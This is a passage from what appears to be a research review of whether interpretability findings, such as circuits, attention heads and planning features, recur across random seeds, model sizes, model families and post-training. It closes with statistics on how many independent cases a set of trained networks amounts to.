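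Knowing the possible representations was not enough to predict which ones a network would learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices, but this was only a tendency. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than a closely related one with matrices of the same size, even though the related one would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

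Researchers dispute whether the networks multiply matrices at all. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture, training 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Apart from sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. Most neurons instead responded to cosets, which are sets of permutations such as the 24 permutations of five objects that put a given object in a given place. On their account, the network works out which cosets contain $ab$ and favours answers in the same cosets. For cosets defined by one object's place, the number that contain both $ab$ and an answer $c$ equals the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, so the two accounts predict almost the same scores.

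An intervention favours the coset account. Each neuron adds a number for $a$ to a number for $b$, and the two cancel when $ab$ belongs to the neuron's set. But the neuron then turns negative sums into zero, so it can also output zero when $ab$ is not in the set. Stander and colleagues instead took the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only when the two numbers cancel. The networks' already tiny average error fell further, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

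Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, took a step towards reconciling the two accounts. They found that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors inside the network. They wrote a program that uses this explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, about three times as fast as trying every input. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained on five objects. It was lower for the others, either because those networks depart from the explanation or because the calculated bound was too loose to show that they fit. Nobody has yet shown, by this demanding standard, that one explanation covers every seed.

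The choice of account also affects how much the seeds seem to vary. Stander and colleagues found neurons that were tied to the same subgroup but appeared under different representations in different runs. Chughtai and colleagues' method would count these as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues regard their behaviour as identical. Some of the variation between seeds therefore comes from how researchers describe the networks, but probably not all of it, since there are 156 subgroups a network could use.

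### Neurons and attention heads

Researchers can't list the possible solutions for a language model in this way, so they usually look for matching parts. Gurnee and colleagues used five networks the size of GPT-2 small and five the size of GPT-2 medium. Networks of the same size shared a training recipe but had different random seeds. For each neuron in one network, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four networks of that size, using activations over 100 million tokens. Some correlation would arise by chance, so they subtracted the correlation that remained after scrambling the other network's neurons with a random rotation. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

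Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized network passed, a little over 1%, compared with about 4% in a small one. The neurons that passed were usually easy to interpret. One was active in medical text, for example, and another made the model less likely to predict years between 1700 and 2050. They also tended to match about equally well in all the other seeds, so checking a neuron against one other seed gave a fair idea of how well it would match in the rest.

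These figures now look like a poor measure of how much the seeds have in common. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. More importantly, McCann's rotations between Pythia seeds suggest that two networks can hold much the same information without sharing any neurons. A low share of matching neurons therefore mostly shows that seeds divide information among neurons differently.

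Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a similar comparison for attention heads, with many more runs. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, using 50 seeds for each kind with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each kind the size of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns over 100 prompts in the same layer of every other seed's network, and averaged those similarities. A score of 1 means identical patterns. In one eight-layer network, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth, and the middle layers were the least stable in the other deep networks too.

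The measure itself may produce part of this dip. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so almost any of them would make a good match, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. The scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 tokens to 50. A score of 0.70 does not mean "70% the same". Unstable heads can still matter to the network. In later layers, removing them tended to do more harm than removing stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy.

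A comparison of two recipes on the same measure is easier to interpret. When Bali and colleagues switched from Adam, a standard training method, to AdamW, a variant designed to keep weights from growing too large, heads in the deeper networks became noticeably more alike across seeds. The networks predicted almost exactly as well as before. So a recipe can affect how much the mechanism varies between seeds, and a developer who measured only performance would not notice.

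### When and where a head forms

Trott followed 1-back heads through training. These are the previous-token heads that induction depends on. Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and gave each network sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, each head $h$ has a score

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

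where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $i-1$ when it is working on token $i$. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

The highest score in each network rose at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Curves from two networks of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. These correlations are limited evidence of agreement, because any two curves that start low, climb at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated. Better evidence is that a single curve, fitted to all the networks at once, accounted for 95% of the variation and put the start of the climb between steps 512 and 2,000.

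The layer where these heads formed was much less consistent across seeds. In the six-layer Pythia-14m, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott reads this as limited agreement, which is fair for the exact layer. But attention to the previous token was weaker on average in later layers, and changing the seed seems to move the heads between neighbouring layers more than from one end of the network to the other.

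Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study shows when an attention pattern appears but does not show that the heads do the same job.

### Two heads or three

He and colleagues tested function directly, first in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry numbers forward from each step to the next. Each network carried six numbers, called hidden units, and learned to report without error whether the count of 1s so far was odd or even.

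To find where a network stores its running answer, He and colleagues ran it on two different beginnings of a sequence, copied the values of some hidden units from one run into the other, and let the network continue. If those units carry the running answer, the final output should follow the beginning the values came from. They tried every set of units on every combination of beginnings and endings. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. Its size was therefore the same in only about half of all pairs of networks.

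They then studied indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small and five networks of the same size that Stanford researchers had trained with one recipe and different seeds. All six networks got at least 98.9% of the sentences right. As in their certification experiments, they swapped attention heads between prompts. The table shows how often this switched the answer for the best single head, the best pair and the best three, along with the smallest set that switched it more than 90% of the time (8.4 means head 4 of layer 8).

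| Network | Best head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

At the 90% threshold, each of the five seeds needs two heads and GPT-2 small needs three. At 95%, seeds 49 and 343 also need three. He et al. present this as equally accurate networks having different circuits. It is less clear that the mechanisms differ, because the threshold can turn a small difference in a continuous score into a difference of one head. Seed 343 passes the 90% threshold by half a percentage point, and its score could easily move by that much on another sample of 2,048 prompt pairs.

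The number of heads needed can also change within a single run. He and colleagues examined seed 21 at five points in the second half of its training. At the 95% threshold, it needed two heads at the first and last points and three at the points between, while its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The success rate of its best pair only drifted between 0.937 and 0.963, crossing the threshold, so it would be odd to say that the network had abandoned its mechanism and later returned to it. The best pair's success rate varies more across the five seeds, from 0.905 to 0.975, so the seeds probably do differ, but by degree.

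Two networks with the same mechanism can give different counts. Suppose that a network switches its answer once the swapped heads carry 80% of the information about which name was repeated. Swapping two heads is enough if they carry 45% each, but if three heads carry 30% each, all three must be swapped. The heads could be doing the same job at the same stage in both networks, and differ only in how much of the information each one carries. The recurrent networks' counts of two, three and four may well reflect only this kind of difference. Equal counts don't show that two networks work alike either, because two heads might work in parallel in one network and in sequence in the other.

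The layers are more informative than the counts. In all five seeds, the pair consists of one head in layer 8 and another in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and most of the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A natural guess is that each seed has one dominant S-inhibition head and one dominant name mover. He et al. matched heads to known functions only in GPT-2 small, so this guess needs checking, for instance by path patching from the layer 8 head to the later one. If the guess is right, the recipe largely determines the stages of the circuit and their depth, while the seed determines which heads in a layer perform each function and how they divide it. Even then, five successes in five runs show only that more than 55% of runs would give this result, and a reader can pick out this pattern only after seeing the results.

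At every threshold between 47% and 90%, GPT-2 small needs more heads than any of the five Stanford seeds, because its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. The difference isn't purely an effect of the seed, since OpenAI and Stanford used different recipes. For example, the Stanford networks scale attention differently in each layer, and they were trained on an imitation of OpenAI's data. Still, GPT-2 small, where researchers first described this circuit and have studied it most, is the exception among the six networks.

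### Seeds that fall into clusters

In these experiments, networks trained from different seeds all did the task about equally well, and their differences mattered mainly to someone studying their internals. Networks from different seeds can also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Biderman and colleagues describe work on networks close to the point where an ability first emerges, where random variation between runs produces clusters of networks that generalise in different ways. They report that the clusters correspond to different internal mechanisms and to different loss basins, which are separate regions of possible weights where the network does well on its training objective. The evidence for the different mechanisms comes from the experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) on attention patterns in hundreds of small models.

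Other researchers have reported distributions with two peaks across seeds. Trott sees a possible small-scale parallel in Pythia-14m, where 1-back heads tend to form in layer 3 or layer 4, and suggests that training may have several "attractors", or arrangements it tends to settle into.

When seeds form clusters, their average may not describe any of them. In Pythia-14m, for example, an average position of layer 3.5 would not. A small sample can also miss a cluster. If a fifth of a recipe's runs end up in the smaller of two clusters, a sample of five seeds will miss that cluster about a third of the time, and a sample of ten will miss it about a tenth of the time. Researchers who found the same circuit in all five seeds might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the recipe always produces it.

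It is hard to say how common such clusters are. Biderman and colleagues describe them near the thresholds where abilities emerge, and a network that has learned a task thoroughly may be past the threshold for that task. But a large language model of any size presumably has some abilities it has only just acquired.

### What the recipe fixes

Most of these results fit the simple rule that the recipe determines whatever strongly affects the training objective, and the rest varies by chance. The numbering of heads within a layer has no effect on the objective, so it is arbitrary. Splitting a job among three heads instead of two probably has very little effect. But a language model that can't identify the previous token will predict text badly, and heads that attend to that token appear across seeds at about the same time in training.

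The rule also helps explain the clusters. Training scores a network only on its training data, so the objective does not favor either of two mechanisms that do equally well there and differ only on unfamiliar inputs. Chance can then determine which mechanism the network learns, even though users would care a great deal about the difference.

This rule is only rough, though. The networks that combined permutations often failed to learn a representation that would have worked better, so how easily training can reach a solution must matter as well as how good the solution is. The AdamW results also show that a change with almost no effect on performance can still make networks trained from different seeds more alike.

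For a task that networks learn well, the recipe probably fixes the kind of computation, the information the network keeps track of, roughly how deep in the network each stage happens and, at least for simple heads, when they form. The seed determines which neurons and heads carry out the computation, how they divide it and, where several versions of a solution are available, which of them the network uses. The evidence is strongest for what varies with the seed, because one clear difference between two seeds shows that the recipe doesn't fix that property. The evidence for what the recipe does fix comes from a few kinds of small network and some very simple tasks.

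The more specifically a claim describes a circuit found in one network, the less likely it is to hold for another seed. "Heads in the middle-to-late layers carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence" has a fair chance of holding after retraining. "Three heads are enough" is much less likely to hold, and "heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are enough" has almost no chance. If the claim is about how the network will behave on inputs unlike its training data, even careful wording won't help much, and the researcher should train and test more seeds.

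## Whether mechanisms recur across sizes, recipes and model families

Someone who wants to reuse a published circuit usually has a network that differs from the original by more than its random seed. Their network may be larger, come from another developer or have had further training. Researchers have studied all three differences, but rarely one at a time.

### Larger networks from the same family

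In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in the Pythia models, which come in many sizes and have 154 checkpoints each. The tasks were indirect-object identification, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, subject-verb agreement, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the network's performance.

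Models of different sizes formed the same kinds of heads at similar points in training. Name movers, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. But individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as the days of the week lost that role, and a head six layers deeper took it over. The network's performance stayed roughly the same.

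To see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues split Pythia-160m's indirect-object circuit into three steps. For each step, they ablated the heads thought to perform it and measured how much the network's preference for the right name fell. They then divided that drop by the drop from ablating every head that could have contributed to the step. The resulting ratios were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady while heads swapped roles, and were also high in larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

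The larger models used duplicate token heads, but Pythia-160m did not. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

This was good evidence that an algorithm can persist across model sizes while its components change. The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm in this detail for only one task. A share of 50% also means that heads nobody has described may be involved. And since all the models learned from the same data, the study could not show what happens under another training recipe, which later work has examined.

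### The same task in different families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three open models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have different training data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small subnetworks in a layer. Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attend and ablated each group. For many of these groups, Xu also ablated ten random groups of the same size from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on indirect-object identification in percentage points, with the average for the random groups in brackets.

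| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

All three models ranked the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts, but a different group of heads mattered most in each. Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks, for 12 combinations of task and model, and reports that no two combinations shared both the most important group and a similar effect. Xu concludes that the method carries over to new models but the circuits do not, so researchers should work out the circuit in each model separately.

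The results for OLMo and OLMoE look similar on a task about who lives in which city. Previous-token heads mattered most in both models. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 32 points from 79 in OLMo and by 38 points from 91 in OLMoE, or about 40% of the original accuracy in each case.

The heads that matter most are also an imperfect guide to the algorithm, since one network may have a backup that another with the same algorithm lacks. The choice of heads matters too. Xu chose name movers by their attention alone, and ablating them slightly improved Pythia 1B's accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also required that ablating a head weaken the preference for the right name. They measured the size of that preference instead of accuracy, and found that name movers and related heads did most of the last step in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

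Another reason to check some of Xu's results is that Xu reports GPT-2 small preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang, Variengien and colleagues found 99.3%. The prompts or the scoring probably differ. Even so, scoring can't easily explain a loss of 82 points in one model and a small gain in another, and the models do seem to depend on previous-token heads to very different degrees. Xu can't tell whether the family or the seed is responsible, because the study has only one training run of each model.

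Xu also suggests that other computations in mixture-of-experts models tend to build on previous-token heads, since these heads were the most important ones in OLMoE for three of the four tasks. But in one of the three, ablating them lowered performance by 6 points, compared with 5 for the heads chosen for the task. The suggestion therefore rests on two clear cases in one model, and one of them also appears in OLMo.

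### Agreement on concepts but not on layers

Two networks may share one aspect of a mechanism and differ in another, as the networks trained from different seeds did. Wilam (2026) looked for this in *What, Where, and How*, using two code-writing models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The study covers 58 programming concepts in Python, such as the "for" loop, and 57 in Rust.

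For each concept, Wilam collected the set $A$ of neurons that were active on every prompt that used it. A second set, $B$, contains the neurons that were active when the same keyword appeared without doing its job, for instance inside a comment. The share of neurons specific to the concept is then

$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

where $A \setminus B$ means the neurons in $A$ but not in $B$. The two models ranked the concepts similarly by this share, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Unrelated rankings would give about zero, so this is real agreement, though it leaves more than half of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

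In the two code models, neurons specific to a concept were most prominent at different depths, roughly two thirds of the way through Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28) and one fifth of the way through DeepSeek (layers 6 and 7 of 32). The important heads had stayed at similar depths across the GPT-2-type networks trained from different seeds, but those networks shared a recipe. For simple keywords such as "import" and "break", Qwen's neuron sets grew sharply in layers 2 and 3, whereas DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layer 10 or later.

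Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own circuitry, and that the model determines where that circuitry sits and how it develops. The distinction is useful, but the measurements are rather indirect. Wilam used the same cut-off for calling a neuron active in both models, which could explain some of the gap between layers if one model's activations are larger in general. The agreement on concepts may come partly from the keywords. Wilam argues that a concept gets a larger share when its keyword is less ambiguous, and two models could both reflect that without computing anything in the same way. Wilam tested the neurons by ablation only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven concepts with reported results, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly, and "break" failed because ablating random neurons had a larger effect.

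The list of concepts to look for is a reasonable starting point for moving a result from one of these models to the other, but the layer number is not.

### Predicting a circuit in a larger network

If circuits partly carry over from one network to another, software might learn how the two correspond and predict where a circuit will be. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried this within the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*.

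They start with a list $s$ of scores for how important each component of a small network is to a task. A table of weights $W$ converts it into a list for the larger network:

$$m = \sigma(sW)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1. They then run the larger network on a corrupted prompt, one altered so that it no longer calls for the original answer, and set each component $j$ to a mixture:

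$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j\,A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\,A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

A component with $m_j$ near 1 gets its activation from the original prompt, and one with $m_j$ near 0 keeps the corrupted activation. Training adjusts $W$ until the output resembles that on the original prompt, with a penalty for restoring too many components. In the hardest test, $W$ was trained on five tasks and used to predict the circuit for a sixth.

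A predicted circuit's score is how much of the network's performance it preserves, averaged over circuits of different sizes. When circuits in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model were predicted from the 1-billion one, the average score for an unseen task was 0.44. An untrained $W$ scored 0.25, and the ordinary method of measuring each component's importance directly in the larger network scored 0.38.

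The prediction beat the direct method on this network, where the direct method did badly. For subtraction, the direct method scored 0.25, no better than an untrained $W$. In larger Llama models and in Qwen, where the direct method worked well, the predictions fell far short of it. Shao and colleagues report the share of the direct score that the prediction recovers. For multiple-choice questions, this is 45–50% for the 8-billion Llama model and 28–33% for Qwen. These figures overstate the prediction's success, because an untrained $W$ recovers about a quarter of the direct score in the same networks. The last column below instead gives the share of the direct method's improvement over an untrained $W$ that the prediction recovers.

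| Source and target | Untrained $W$ | Predicted circuit | Direct method | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

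(Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the whole network.) Even these scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best result from up to three ways of training $W$.

In one control, Shao and colleagues shuffled the small network's scores before converting them, and the average for the 3-billion Llama model fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Most of the improvement for that model therefore depended on which components mattered in the small network. Another control, which matched components by relative depth with no training, scored 0.25 on every task. Depth may help narrow a search, but on its own it did not predict a circuit even within one family.

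This method also requires access to the target network's internals. Learning $W$ took tens of thousands of examples from other tasks, with interventions on the larger network throughout.

### Circuit size in seven models

Audits by He and colleagues also compared models within the same family. The seven models came from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families and had between 0.36 and 7.6 billion parameters. All were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests. Three of the Qwen models recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, switching the answer required swapping exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models.

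The number therefore doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, and interpolating between the smallest and largest of the three models would have given the wrong number for the middle one. This is compatible with larger Pythia models having larger circuits, because He and colleagues counted only the heads that switch the answer, not whole circuits. As with the GPT-2-type seeds, a difference of one head need not mean a different mechanism. Refusal of harmful requests, by contrast, depended on a single internal direction in all five models tested.

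### Giving a trained network a new objective

Later versions of a network descend from it, so one might expect their mechanisms to match better than those of separately trained networks. According to Shao and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. But a fine-tuned language model usually still predicts the next token. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies a more drastic change, in which post-training turns an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model.

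A masked diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text over several passes, using the words on both sides. Developers can make one by taking an ordinary language model and continuing its training with this objective. Kong and colleagues compared two such models with the ones they were made from: Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B. They used two tasks that a model can do by reading from left to right and two that depend on the whole text. The whole-text tasks were Countdown, in which the model writes an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target, and filling in a missing phrase in the middle of a passage.

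In each model, they kept the 1,000 connections that mattered most to a task. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the ancestor and descendant shared, calculated from the overlap scores. It also shows the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance, before and after the change.

| Task | Shared, Qwen pair | Shared, LLaMA pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
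|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 320 | 160 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 100 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 62 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 370 | 35 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the new training preserved old mechanisms where they still suited the task and reorganised the rest. The computation moved to much earlier layers on both whole-text tasks in both pairs, which supports this conclusion well. The shared connections support it less well, because the Qwen pair shared more of them on the missing-phrase task than on indirect-object identification.

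Interventions provide some evidence that even a modest overlap can contain the connections that matter for a task. On indirect-object identification, ablating the shared connections cut accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of random unshared connections left it at about 92%.

Kong and colleagues studied only prompts that both the ancestor and the descendant answered correctly, so the differences they found are not simply between successes and failures. This restriction left only about 20% of the Countdown prompts. They also point out that the objective, the data and the way the model generates text all changed together. Continuing to train the ancestor on the new data with its old objective would help show how much of the difference was due to the objective alone. Without that comparison, the safest conclusion is that networks with a common ancestor do not necessarily share a mechanism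 once training has changed what the network has to do.

### Looking for Claude's planning in open models

Most circuit researchers study a small open model in the hope of learning about larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, instead started from a finding about a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature for "rabbit" that affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Changing the planned word also changed the rest of the line.

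Hanna and Ameisen split this kind of planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one easy task, a model had to prepare only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it had to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Ablating the features for "accountant" and similar words made the models worse at choosing "an". Where models had failed, multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in some of the smaller models. Those models apparently had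 part of the mechanism even though they could not do the task reliably.

Couplets gave a different result. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

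If a model plans backward, steering it towards a new rhyme should also change the words before the rhyme to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so although steering had changed the earlier words, it had not made the new rhyme easier to reach. In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models had features that prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

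A Qwen model and Claude can both write a rhyming couplet, but Qwen mostly selects its rhyme near the end of the line, whereas Claude represented a candidate word earlier. Size is one possible reason, since Qwen's planning improved with scale on the simpler tasks. The models also differ in family and training, and Hanna and Ameisen could not compare other families because similarly capable open models lacked suitable tools.

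Other comparisons with Claude are less thorough. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, look similar to Claude's. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model rated 1,000 diagrams of Gemma-2 2B's computations, and researchers then examined the ten most promising by hand. One came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Gemma may have been planning, or it may just associate "North Fork" with rivers. Telling which would require intervening on the river features, and one example picked from 1,000 is little evidence of how often Gemma plans.

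### From small open models to large closed ones

People often want to apply findings from small open models to the closed models that the public uses. Doing so usually involves all the changes above at once, since the closed model is larger, comes from another recipe and has had different later training. If a claim had an independent 80% chance of holding after each of four changes (seed, size, family and later training), it would have about a 41% chance of holding after all four.

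Shao and colleagues observe that most circuit research stops at around 8 billion parameters. One exception is a study by Lieberum and colleagues (2023) of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Shao and colleagues cite the study as a case where mechanisms persist at scale. Xu cites it as a case where a model uses different heads for the same task, which is compatible with Shao and colleagues' reading.

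Xu argues that a circuit found in one company's model will not transfer to another's if the differences among billion-parameter models persist in models of 70 billion parameters or more. Nobody has shown that the differences persist at that size, and they should shrink as models grow if the Platonic hypothesis extends to mechanisms.

The choice of tasks is also a problem, because researchers pick tasks that small models can do, and those tend to be simple. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. If so, even perfect agreement between models on indirect-object identification would be weak evidence about, for example, how a model decides whether to deceive someone.

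Inferring that a large model lacks a mechanism because small models lack it is especially risky. Someone who had studied only Qwen-3 could easily have concluded that language models do not plan a line of verse around its rhyme, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku did. A positive finding generalizes somewhat better if the mechanism recurs in several families and performs a function every language model needs, as induction heads do. A trend across sizes is also more useful than a single circuit. Planning grows with size in Qwen-3, which is a reason to look for it in larger models, though the trend is not enough to predict at what size it will appear or what form it will take.

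Developers could improve this evidence without releasing their weights by testing claims that outsiders have published about open models on their own models and reporting which ones held. Reports on a few dozen claims, including the failures, would give outsiders their first real estimate of how often a finding in a small open model also holds in a large closed one.

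## How many independent cases a set of networks amounts to

Suppose a developer reports finding a published circuit in all 18 networks its staff examined, nine seeds from each of two training recipes. Counting these as 18 separate confirmations seems wrong, because seeds of the same recipe might have matched anyway. But the similarity between seeds also lets a researcher study one and make claims about the next. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many independent cases such a set amounts to, and the answer depends on what the claim is about.

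### Two recipes with nine seeds each

Let $y_{ij}$ be what a researcher measures in seed $j$ of recipe $i$. It could be a graded score, or just 1 if the network contains the mechanism and 0 if it doesn't. Write it as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the recipes that the claim covers, $a_i$ is how far recipe $i$'s own average lies from $\mu$, and $e_{ij}$ is how far this seed lies from its recipe's average. If $A$ is the variance of $a_i$ and $B$ is the variance of $e_{ij}$, the intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between recipes:

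$$r = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Now take $k$ recipes, chosen at random, with $m$ seeds each. The average over all $km$ networks varies around $\mu$ with variance

$$\frac{A}{k} + \frac{B}{km} = \frac{A+B}{km}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big]$$

If every network came from a different recipe, the average of $n$ networks would have variance $(A+B)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

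Researchers who test a teaching method on whole classes use the same divisor, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the design effect. In that field $r$ is mostly below 0.2, but it could be much higher for networks, because networks trained from one recipe with different seeds share everything except a few random choices.

With two recipes, nine seeds each and a correlation of $r = 0.9$ between networks from the same recipe, the 18 networks count as $18/8.2$, or about 2.2, independent networks. Even 900 seeds per recipe would leave the figure at 2.2, because with $k$ recipes it can never exceed $k/r$. If all 18 networks have the mechanism, the lower confidence limit on the share of networks that have it is only about a quarter, compared with about 0.85 if the 18 were independent.

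The same 18 training runs are worth more if they cover more recipes:

| Recipes × seeds | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 9 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 × 3 | 15 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 9 × 2 | 16.4 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 18 × 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

### Claims about a single recipe

A researcher may only want to know whether another seed of the same recipe would contain the mechanism. If a share $p$ of all networks contain it, then finding it in one seed raises the chance for another seed of that recipe from $p$ to

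$$p + r(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, the chance rises from 50% to 95%. With $r = 0.1$ it rises only to 55%. So the high correlation that shrinks 18 networks to about two also makes one network a very good guide to the others from its recipe. (This is the earlier calculation with Beta$(a,a)$ distributions in another form, with $r = 1/(2a+1)$.)

A single seed differs from its recipe's average with variance $B$, which is a tenth of the total variance when $r = 0.9$. It therefore estimates that average as precisely as ten networks from ten different recipes estimate the average over recipes. By the same measure, nine seeds are equivalent to 90 networks from different recipes for a claim about their own recipe, while all 18 are equivalent to 2.2 for a claim about recipes in general.

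The first of those numbers can mislead, because $r$ is an average over recipes. Suppose that in 45% of recipes every seed has the mechanism, in another 45% none does, and in the remaining 10% each seed independently has a 50% chance of having it. Then $r$ is exactly 0.9, but in one recipe out of ten, a single seed tells us nothing about the others. Someone with several seeds of the recipe in question can check directly whether they agree, but someone with only one is relying on what other recipes were like, which is a warranting fact in Norton's sense and needs its own evidence.

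### How often language models make the same mistakes

Measurements of $r$ for mechanisms are hard to find. Researchers have much more often measured whether different language models make the same mistakes, which is a related question.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%.

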